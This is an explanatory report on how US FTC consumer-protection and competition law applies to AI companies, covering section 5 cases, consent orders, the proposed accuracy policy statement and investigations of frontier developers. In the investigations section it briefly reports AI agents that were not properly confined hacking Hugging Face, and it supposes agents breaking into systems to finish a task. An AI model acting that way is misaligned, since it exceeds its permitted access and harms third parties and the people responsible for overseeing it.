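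Subscribers paid $20 million during the five months, so refunds could total roughly that much at most. To get any of it without the company's agreement, the FTC would have to use section 19. Messages showing that staff discussed the false claim and left it up would be good evidence of dishonesty. The company would then argue that subscribers had still received most of what they paid for. Many companies would rather settle for a smaller sum than spend years fighting the case.

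Suppose that two years later, with the order in force, the company advertises a new filter but leaves it off for 90 days. According to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, each breach of an order is a separate violation, and if the company continues to disobey, each day counts separately. The possible penalty depends on how a court counts the violations.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
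|---|---|---|
| Each of 12 different advertisements | 12 | $0.6 million |
| Each day the company left the false claim up | 90 | $4.8 million |
| Each email repeating the claim to a subscriber | 200,000 | $10.6 billion |

The last figure is a legal ceiling, and a court would be unlikely to impose it on this company. In 1981 a federal appeals court agreed that each of about 18 million items *Reader's Digest* had mailed in breach of an FTC order was a separate violation, yet it upheld a total penalty of $1.75 million. Judges setting a penalty consider how culpable the company was, its record and its ability to pay. The ceiling is most useful to the FTC in settlement talks. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken a 2012 privacy order, which came from an earlier settlement that included no fine.

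The FTC's power over a company grows sharply after the first case, so a developer already under an order has a much stronger financial reason to check its safety claims than one that has never dealt with the FTC.

### Why the FTC rarely writes consumer rules

If the FTC had a rule on AI safety claims, it could seek fines the first time a company broke it. But since 1975, section 18 of the Act has required extra steps for rules against unfair or deceptive practices, beyond the usual proposal and public comments. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, define it specifically, and offer informal hearings where interested parties may cross-examine witnesses to a limited extent.

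Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor, found that rules made under this procedure had taken more than five years on average. The FTC can work faster when few people object, as it did with its 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. A procedural mistake can also void a rule. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The rule's main provisions were due to take effect days later.

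If an AI rule took five years to make, several generations of models would be released in the meantime. Slow rulemaking was a much weaker excuse for the SEC in crypto, because it could make or waive rules through the ordinary procedure and chose not to.

### Data security by settlement

The FTC has already regulated data security, a fast-changing technical field, mostly through settlements. Its early cases accused companies of deception for breaking their promises to protect personal information. In 2005 it went further and charged BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain, with unfairness for weak protection of customers' card details, without alleging a broken promise. Each complaint listed the failings, such as default passwords and unencrypted files, and other companies' lawyers treated these lists as a guide to what the FTC would tolerate.

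In a 2014 article, the legal scholars Solove and Hartzog reviewed the FTC's privacy cases since the late 1990s and described the settlements as a common law of privacy. They counted about 170 complaints, nearly all of which had ended in settlement, with hardly any producing a court opinion. They found that the FTC had moved from holding companies to their own promises towards setting minimum standards that applied whatever a company had promised, and that some of these standards had become nearly as specific as rules. They thought the FTC's enforcement was fairly predictable because its settlements were consistent.

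Another law professor, Justin Hurwitz, disputed the comparison in 2016. Judges develop common law by hearing both sides and explaining why one wins. A settlement records what the FTC alleged and what one company agreed to, and a company may sign because the terms are cheap rather than because the FTC is right. Solove and Hartzog accurately describe how companies behave, but Hurwitz better explains how much legal authority the settlements carry. These views are compatible because a company's lawyers can sensibly follow settlements that no court has approved.

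The hotel company Wyndham was the first company to have an appeals court review the FTC's power over data security. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and let its hotels use easily guessed passwords. Wyndham argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed.

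In August 2015 the Third Circuit ruled for the FTC. Judge Thomas Ambro, who would write the Coinbase petition ruling ten years later, held that weak security could be unfair even though criminals did the immediate damage. On fair notice, he held that Wyndham only needed to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful under the statute's test. Hackers had already breached the company twice, so this was not difficult to foresee. Ambro agreed with Wyndham that consent orders did little to clarify the law's specific requirements, but he found the FTC's published complaints and its guide for businesses useful. Wyndham settled that December on a 20-year order without a fine.

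LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, had more success. File-sharing software that an employee had installed on a work computer exposed a document with personal information about 9,300 patients. A security firm found the document, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD declined, passed the information to the FTC. The FTC's administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015 because nobody had shown that any patient was harmed or likely to be. The commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme.

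In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, threw out the order. The court assumed for argument's sake that LabMD's security had been unfair, but objected that the order did not tell LabMD to stop any particular practice. If the FTC later sought penalties for violating the order, a judge would have to decide what "reasonable" security meant and would end up supervising the company's computers. By then LabMD had long since stopped accepting specimens, partly, it said, because of the cost of the dispute.

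The FTC began writing more detailed security orders, which specified measures such as access controls and encryption and required senior managers to certify compliance. An order telling an AI developer to take "reasonable" steps against misuse would also be vulnerable in the Eleventh Circuit. The FTC would have to name the tests or filters it wanted, even though the best methods may change within a year and the agency has few AI specialists.

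### How Section 5 differs from securities law

Under Section 5, the FTC considers whether a company's conduct misled or injured people, whereas the SEC's registration cases were about whether a product belonged inside a regulatory system.

| | SEC and a token | FTC and an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Before selling | Company must register or find an exemption | Company needs no permission |
| Main issue in court | Whether the sale was an investment contract | Whether a claim was misleading or a practice unfair |
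| False statement or injury | Not needed in a registration case | One or the other, actual or likely |
| Money in a first case | Fines and surrendered profits | Usually no fine; refunds through section 19 |
| Regular inspection | Yes, for registered exchanges and brokers | No, apart from firms under an order |
| How to comply | Register, use an exemption or withdraw | Often, correct the claim or the practice |
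| Private lawsuits under the same law | Yes | No |

Coinbase and the SEC mostly agreed about what Coinbase did but disagreed about how the law classified it. An appeals court's ruling on that question would have affected hundreds of tokens. In a deception case, the law is mostly settled, and the parties argue about one company's words and records. Such a case is less likely to reach an appeals court, and a ruling that one developer lied about its filter would give other developers little guidance on what filters they need.

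AI companies will also find it harder to make the crypto industry's strongest complaint, that it had no workable way to comply. A company can always comply with the ban on deception by making its claims true or withdrawing them. Unfairness cases are more likely to resemble the crypto disputes, because the FTC would be deciding which safeguards are good enough, and a developer could reasonably say it hadn't been told what was required.

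On its own, Section 5's ban on deception also gives AI developers a reason to be vague about safety. A developer that publishes detailed safety commitments gives the FTC something to check, while one that publishes nothing faces less risk of a deception claim. Customers and investors may still demand assurances, and a state law that requires developers to publish safety policies would reduce the advantage of silence.

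The FTC Act is weakest against dangers that have not yet caused harm. If a developer falsely claims to have tested a model for dangerous abilities, the FTC can sue before anybody misuses the model. If the developer skips the tests and says nothing, the FTC would probably have to rely on unfairness and prove that substantial injury was likely. In 2016, at an earlier stage of the LabMD case, the Eleventh Circuit doubted that "likely" could cover a low-probability harm. A 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 million, but on that reading only the certain loss would clearly qualify.

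The victims might also be bystanders, such as a hospital that an attacker disables with a model's help. The FTC would have to argue that their injuries count as injuries to consumers, which is plausible for the hospital's patients but less clear for the hospital itself. The agency has also left some technical dangers to others. Before 1980 it rejected a petition for a rule on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise were studying their safety.

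Registration avoids these problems because the duty applies before any harm occurs. The SEC stopped Telegram from delivering its tokens without showing that any buyer had lost money. The FTC has no power to make a developer submit a model for review before release, and no plausible reading of Section 5 would give it that power.

### Who controls the FTC

The president now has more direct control over how the FTC uses these powers. The law had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and lower courts sided with her because a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld the same protection for an earlier FTC commissioner.

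The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled whatever remained of that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the Constitution gives this power to the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, joined by two colleagues, argued that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote that Congress might never have given such agencies so much power had it known the president would control them, and that a president would probably veto any attempt to take it back.

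No more than three of the five commissioners may still belong to one party, but Slaughter (2026), in *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter*, called this rule "relatively meaningless" if a president can dismiss the members from the other party. After a Republican commissioner left in November 2025, only two members remained, both Republicans (Lathrop GPM, *Slate of FTC Commissioners Continues to Take Shape in 2025*). Without a minority commissioner, nobody can publish dissents like those Peirce wrote at the SEC, which gave the crypto industry many of its arguments.

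The White House was steering the agency's AI work before the ruling. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past investigations and orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC cancelled one such order that December. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, lawyers at the firm Wiley expect enforcement to follow changes of administration more closely.

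A 20-year consent order may stay in effect through several changes of policy, while how strictly the FTC enforces it may change with each president. AI companies have reason to welcome this when the administration is friendly, but a president who wanted a tougher FTC could replace its leaders just as quickly.

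## The FTC's AI cases and investigations

Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned false advertising by small companies. The agency has also punished a retailer for how it used facial recognition, and for about a year it barred a software company from offering a tool that customers might have used to write fake reviews. Since 2023 it has investigated the developers of the most advanced models, but by early December 2026 it had not charged any of them over a model's safety.

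| Theory | Company | Evidence the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | DoNotPay, "robot lawyer" | Never compared its chatbot's work with a lawyer's | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| False claims | Workado, detector of AI-written text | Claimed 98% accuracy; tests found far less | No payment; must have evidence for its claims |
| False claims | Air AI, software for phone calls | Buyers did not earn what it promised | $18 million judgment; ban on selling business opportunities |
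| False claims | FBA Machine, "AI-powered" online shops | Customers lost more than $15 million | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended; same ban |
| Harmful use | Rite Aid, facial recognition in shops | Thousands of false matches | Five-year ban on the technology; deletion of images and models |
| Tool others could misuse | Rytr, AI writing assistant | Some subscribers generated huge numbers of reviews | Ban on its review tool, which the FTC cancelled in December 2025 |

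### False claims about a product

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases on one day as part of a campaign called Operation AI Comply. Three of the targets, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, sold online shops, claiming that AI would help buyers run them at a profit. The FTC said Ascend alone had taken at least $25 million from customers. The other two targets were DoNotPay and Rytr.

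DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's documents were as good as a human lawyer's and had no lawyers check them. Companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims, so the FTC did not have to prove that any particular document was bad. All five commissioners, including the two Republicans, supported the case.

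In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-generated text as "98 percent accurate". Independent testing showed a much lower rate, according to the Covington lawyer Laura Kim, and the FTC put it at 53% for general writing. DiResta attributes the gap to the underlying model, which had mainly learned to classify academic work, although Workado said that it had developed the tool on a broad range of writing, including blog posts. A frontier developer could make the same mistake by quoting a safety score from one kind of test as if it covered everything the model does.

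The amount the FTC obtained in these cases depended less on the AI than on whether a more specific law applied. Air AI and FBA Machine were selling business opportunities, which an FTC rule covers, so the agency could seek money in its first case. Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, agreed to pay $17 million after the FTC accused it of misleading customers about the size and timing of advances and, as Kim notes, also charged it under the online shoppers' law. Workado had broken no such rule and paid nothing.

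Some of these cases involved hardly any AI. A media conglomerate and two smaller firms sold an advertising service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to listen to people's conversations through their smart devices, with their consent. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

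The SEC has brought similar cases over false claims to investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025, under its new leadership, the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. He had said AI completed customers' purchases, but the SEC alleged that contract workers were doing it by hand. Federal prosecutors charged him too. These are ordinary fraud cases that do not require the SEC to decide whether an AI product is a security, the kind of question that divided judges over tokens.

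Republicans and Democrats on the FTC have mostly agreed about cases of this kind. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chairman in January 2025, said in September 2024 that the agency should enforce existing law against conduct when it involves AI "no differently than when it does not". He also thought it would be foolish to impose comprehensive regulation so early.

### Rite Aid and harm from using AI

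The FTC's most important unfairness case about AI was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that bought the technology rather than developing it. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the person, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

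The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Over one five-day period, it reported the same person in more than 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. In another incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had run it on blurry images from security cameras and phones, had barely trained its staff and had not tracked how often the matches were wrong. The legal test was fairly easy to meet because being searched or thrown out of a shop is a more concrete injury than distress alone, shoppers could not avoid a system that Rite Aid had not told them about, and a shop gains little from accusing the wrong person.

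Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any models it had built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to test the system first and stop using it if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid paid no fine. The company was in bankruptcy and settled, so no judge considered the FTC's legal theory.

This case might worry a developer accused of weak safeguards more than any of the advertising cases, because the FTC defined minimum precautions for an AI system without relying on a promise the company had made. But all three commissioners who voted for it were Democrats. Since 2025 the FTC has "curtailed" enforcement over what AI products can do, according to DiResta, and concentrated on what companies say about them.

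### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a subscription service that used generative AI to draft emails, articles and other text, with one option for testimonials and reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that a subscriber could type very little and get a detailed, genuine-sounding review, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

The FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, an old legal theory used against suppliers who equip others to cheat. It also called the review tool unfair because it could flood the market with false reviews and had almost no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering any service dedicated to producing reviews or testimonials, or advertised for that purpose, but let it keep selling the rest of its writing software.

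Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, dissented in September 2024 and again when the majority made the order final on December 16. In his dissent, Ferguson argued that the same reasoning would condemn makers of pencils, printers and billboards, since people can use all of them for false advertising. He warned that the FTC risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

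### How the FTC cancelled the order

Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI on January 23, 2025, and it led to the AI Action Plan that July. The plan told the FTC to check that investigations begun under the previous administration did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that had this effect.

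On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, a year and six days after making it final. It was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. A company normally gets 30 days to respond when an agency wants to reopen an order, but Rytr agreed to the change and waived that right. The vote was 2–0 because only Ferguson and another Republican, Mark Meador, were left on the commission.

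The legal argument is in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The two commissioners wrote that earlier cases had recognised the means-and-instrumentalities theory in at least three situations:

- The supplier writes the deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

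They found that the complaint did not fit any of these. It did not allege that Rytr had written false reviews for its own use, that the company knew what subscribers were doing with the text, or that anyone had published a false review. The product also had honest uses, such as giving a real customer a first draft to edit. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint described no actual injury and offered no evidence that one was likely.

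The point about missing evidence is persuasive. Someone who generates thousands of reviews is probably not reviewing their own purchases, but that inference about a few subscribers is weak evidence for charging the company that sold them the software. The FTC could have asked those subscribers or looked for the reviews online.

The argument about legitimate use is weaker. As evidence of benefits, the commissioners cited the complaint's statements that the tool quickly produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews, but someone faking reviews would want the same thing. Ferguson's comparison with pencils fits a general writing assistant better than a feature labelled for reviews, and the 2024 order restricted only that feature. Rytr accepted both the order and its removal, so no court has decided which set of commissioners was right.

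### Rytr and the crypto cases the SEC dropped

Like the SEC, the FTC reversed course after the administration changed, and at each agency a Republican commissioner's earlier published dissent became policy. The two agencies gave up different things, but both cited the need to stop burdening a new industry.

| | SEC's crypto suits | FTC's Rytr order |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency gave up | Eight suits, including those against the largest exchanges | One settlement with a small software company |
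| Stage | Before final judgment | After a final order |
| Reason given | At first, policy and not the merits | The complaint never described a violation |
| Protection from a new case | SEC cannot refile the same claims | No promise not to bring a new case |
| Status of similar orders | Firms that settled early mostly stayed bound | DoNotPay's order stayed in force |

The FTC was able to cancel a final order because its own commissioners had issued it. The SEC needed a judge's permission to soften its judgment against Ripple and did not get it. A consent order from the FTC's in-house process is therefore easier for a friendly administration to remove than a court judgment, which gives a company under a 20-year order a reason to wait and lobby.

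The Rytr reversal is weak evidence that AI enforcement will collapse as the crypto registration cases did. The SEC abandoned the theory behind its biggest crypto suits, while the FTC kept bringing the false-advertising cases that make up most of its AI work. The FTC cited its DoNotPay order, which it finalized days before Trump took office, as an example of work it would continue. Its 2024 rule against fake reviews also remains in force, so people who write or sell them can still be fined.

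The 2024 order showed only that one company had agreed to remove one feature. The 2025 order cancelling it gives reasons, and a developer can infer from them that the risk lies in knowing that particular customers are deceiving people. That might discourage a cautious developer from looking closely at how customers use its product, although a developer with obvious warning signs in its records would still have "reason to know".

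### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to those that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The agency responded on July 1, 2026 with a nine-page draft and published it in the Federal Register a week later as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

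The theory has three steps. First, AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their products give the best answer the technology allows. The FTC quotes marketing that describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and Grok as a "truth-seeking" companion, according to PPC Land (2026). Second, consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy to come first. Third, a company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal violates that expectation and so deceives them. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices".

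The theory applies to a deliberate choice to put an undisclosed goal ahead of the user's, not to ordinary mistakes. The FTC also accepts, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out, that a system has to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, and that users sometimes want fiction.

A company could avoid liability by telling users about the other goal. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure would have to be prominent and lasting enough to change what people expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice might not be either if later marketing contradicts it. The law firm Steptoe complains that the FTC gives little guidance on what disclosure would be adequate.

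#### The claim about Colorado

The FTC's main example of a state law that might cause such distortion is Colorado's AI act, which the state rewrote in May 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The agency argues that the act could make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products, so developers might quietly alter accurate outputs to protect themselves. Complying with state law would not be a defence. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but the FTC (2026) said that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme.

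Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its original model puts far fewer older applicants near the top, and the company worries about being sued in Colorado, so it adjusts the rankings to narrow the gap. Under the FTC's theory, the company may be deceiving employers if it still tells them that the software "finds the most qualified candidates". If it explains the adjustment on the sales page and next to each set of results, the deception claim mostly disappears.

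This example weakens the preemption claim. If a company can obey Colorado by adjusting its rankings and obey the FTC by disclosing the adjustment, it can comply with both laws, so they do not conflict in the strict sense. Arnold & Porter expects states to argue this. The FTC could instead rely on a looser test, under which federal law displaces a state law that obstructs the federal law's purpose, but a court would have to accept that a ban on deception is also meant to protect unadjusted AI outputs. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the agency's view. The preemption claim will probably be more useful to companies as an argument in litigation than as a rule they can rely on.

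The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. In the Rite Aid case, the biased results were wrong, so correcting them would have made the system more accurate. Accuracy is harder to judge in the applicant-ranking example, because nobody has an objective list of the best candidates. If the original rankings copied past employers' preferences, the adjusted ones might be more accurate.

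#### Objections and status

Groups with different politics criticized the FTC's draft AI policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the free speech problems of state laws deserved attention, but warned about federal regulators deciding which models are accurate.

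The strength of the First Amendment objection depends on how the FTC uses the policy. Keith Fentonmiller notes in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the Supreme Court has given video games full protection as speech, and he complains that the FTC did not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. The FTC could answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer works if a company advertised a politically neutral model and secretly built a partisan one, but it is much weaker if the company claimed only that its chatbot is helpful, because the agency would be treating nearly any design decision as a broken promise.

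Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, argued more narrowly that the FTC must still prove a material misrepresentation, and noted that the agency's existing AI cases involved companies that had made specific false statements. General praise such as "accurate" looks closer to puffery than to Workado's 98% claim. The evidence that consumers rely on chatbots is also second-hand. PPC Land traces the FTC's figure, that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking, to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. Even if the figure is right, it shows that people trust the answers, not that they rely on the companies' promises.

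Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as for instructions on making a weapon, and a refusal puts another goal ahead of the user's. Most people presumably expect this and most developers disclose it, so a case over it seems unlikely. But the FTC does not say in the draft where routine safety work ends and forbidden steering begins, and a developer could reasonably worry that a future chair would draw the line somewhere else.

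The policy was still a proposal in early December 2026, more than four months after comments closed on July 31. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments at all, since it had not done so for earlier policy statements, and suggests that the agency may be short of AI expertise. The FTC gave the public more of a say than the SEC's staff did before issuing either the 2019 token framework or the 2025 statements on meme coins and staking. But the FTC announced this theory before bringing any case that tested it. All but one of the examples are hypothetical, and the exception is an ordinary false-advertising case.

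### Investigations of chatbots and frontier developers

The FTC's first known investigation of a frontier developer became public in July 2023, when The Washington Post published a leaked 20-page civil investigative demand to OpenAI. The agency asked whether the company had used unfair or deceptive practices in privacy and data security, or had harmed people's reputations through false statements by ChatGPT. It also asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details that March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was disappointed by the leak but would cooperate. The FTC has never announced charges or said publicly how the inquiry ended. The AI Action Plan later told the agency to review inherited investigations of this kind.

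In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies judge whether the products are safe and what they do to limit use by children and teenagers (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the orders also covered how the companies make money from engagement and how they create and approve characters.

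Parents had already sued some of these companies over their children's suicides, but the orders were part of a general study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing. Ferguson said that he also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI.

The inquiry that began in summer 2026 is more adversarial. Ferguson's position had changed after agents that OpenAI had failed to confine properly hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At a September 25 event described in Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said that companies should not avoid blame by talking about AI agents as if they were people. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

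On its face, this is consistent with Ferguson's 2024 dissent in Rytr. Rytr's customers decided what to do with its text, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself. The harder cases will fall in between, for example when a customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into something to finish it. Under his reasoning, the developer would not be liable unless it had reason to know of the danger, and most developers have had reason to know after a year of published incidents.

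On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). A day earlier, leading technology executives had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The accord may matter more than its voluntary status suggests, because it gives the FTC public promises to check.

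The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Most of the detail comes from *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), which relied on one unnamed person for much of it. The table below separates that detail from what the FTC has confirmed.

| Report | Source |
|---|---|
| The investigation began in summer 2026 | FTC, to CBS News |
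| The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations | FTC spokesperson, to CBS News |
| Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | Unnamed person, to Curi |
| The FTC plans to make top executives testify | Unnamed person, to Curi; later partly confirmed |
| The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, and individuals at other AI companies also received demands | FTC spokesperson, to Curi |
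| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, will also receive a request | Press reports; the FTC has not confirmed sending one |

If the account of the documents is right, the FTC is probably preparing a deception theory, which it could test by checking the promises in the companies' marketing materials against incident records. An unfairness theory would be harder, because Hugging Face is a business and the FTC would have to link the break-in to consumer harm.

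Curi suggested that the testimony demands confirmed a warning in Anthropic's share-offering filing that the company would probably continue to attract disproportionate government scrutiny. There is little public evidence for this. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day, and the FTC said that people at other companies had to testify too, though it named only Anthropic. Political direction is a more general concern, because the president can now dismiss Ferguson at will. Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which announced in early October that AI companies must report incidents immediately.

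The investigation is already shaping how companies think about compliance, though by early December the FTC had announced neither charges nor a settlement. Ferguson said at the September event that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concluded that businesses will need permanent logs showing who authorised an agent's task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. He called this a de facto federal standard, but no statute, rule or order requires the logs, so it is more accurately a good guess. Gensler's speeches and the BlockFi settlement became important to crypto lawyers through a similar process. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

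## What competition law can and cannot do about AI

The FTC's two main jobs are protecting consumers and enforcing competition law, also called antitrust law. Competition law bars companies from weakening the rivalry that keeps prices down and pushes products to improve. The Justice Department also enforces it, and states and injured customers can sue under most of the same statutes. Congress passed the main ones in 1890 and 1914, and they cover AI companies because they cover nearly every business.

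### The tools

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal even if they have good effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefit to it. An informal understanding can count as an agreement, but companies that reach the same decision independently have not broken the law.

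Section 2 covers what a single powerful company does. A company can legally become a monopoly by making the best product, but it breaks the law if it wins or keeps monopoly power by shutting rivals out, for example through contracts that stop customers from dealing with anyone else.

The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government challenge mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report deals worth more than about $130 million and usually wait 30 days before completing them, so the government can act before any harm occurs. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. The FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

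The FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, which is also in Section 5 of the FTC Act, reaches slightly further than the Sherman Act. The agency has used it against companies that invited a rival to fix prices, even though no agreement resulted. Only the FTC can enforce the ban on unfair methods of competition, and it cannot fine a first offender. In 2024 it used the same power to issue a rule against most employment contracts that stop workers from joining competitors. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, holding that the FTC had no authority to make such rules, and the agency dropped its appeal a year later. Competition policy therefore comes almost entirely from cases and guidance.

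### The study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information for a general study. Its staff published the results on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. The study examined three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment.

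In each partnership, a cloud company invested in an AI developer, and the developer committed to spend much of the money renting the investor's computers. The cloud company also received a share of the developer's revenue or profits, some say over its decisions, and rights to use or sell its models. The staff saw three dangers: other developers might find it harder to get chips and engineers, the developer in the partnership would find it expensive to switch to another cloud, and the cloud company would learn sensitive information about a business it also competed with.

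The report did not allege that anyone had broken the law, and it created no obligations. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported publishing it but dissented from part of it. The Department of Justice and Stanford hosted a workshop on competition in AI in May 2024, and the department wrote afterwards that concentration could threaten competition and innovation.

Some AI deals may avoid merger review. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. This gave Microsoft most of what a buyer would want without buying the company. According to press reports, the FTC looked into whether the companies had arranged the deal this way to avoid review.

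### Investigations and private suits

The two agencies divided the largest AI companies between them in 2024. The FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Justice Department took Nvidia. Private plaintiffs have filed more of the public cases than the agencies have.

| Matter | Question or allegation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and Microsoft | Whether Microsoft uses its strength in office software and cloud services to favour its own AI | FTC opened the investigation in late 2024 and was questioning competitors in early 2026, according to press reports |
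| Justice Department and Nvidia | Whether Nvidia penalises customers who also buy rivals' chips | Press reports in 2024; no public charges by early 2026 |
| X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI | Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shuts out other chatbots | Filed August 2025; a judge in Texas let it proceed that autumn |
| Penske Media v. Google | Publishers must let Google use their articles in AI answers if they want to appear in search results | Filed September 2025 |
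| ChatGPT subscribers v. Microsoft | Microsoft's exclusive cloud contract limited OpenAI's computing power and kept prices high | Filed October 2025 |

These disputes all concern access to something a competitor or customer needs, such as chips, phones or news articles, and none requires a court to decide whether a model is safe.

### The Google search remedy

The most specific antitrust obligations on an AI product come from a case about web search. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices.

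By September 2025, when Mehta decided on remedies, many people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search box. He did not treat chatbots as part of the search market, but he wanted to stop Google from dominating the chatbot market with the tactics it had used in search. His six-year order covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini, or require phone makers to install it to get other Google products. It must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

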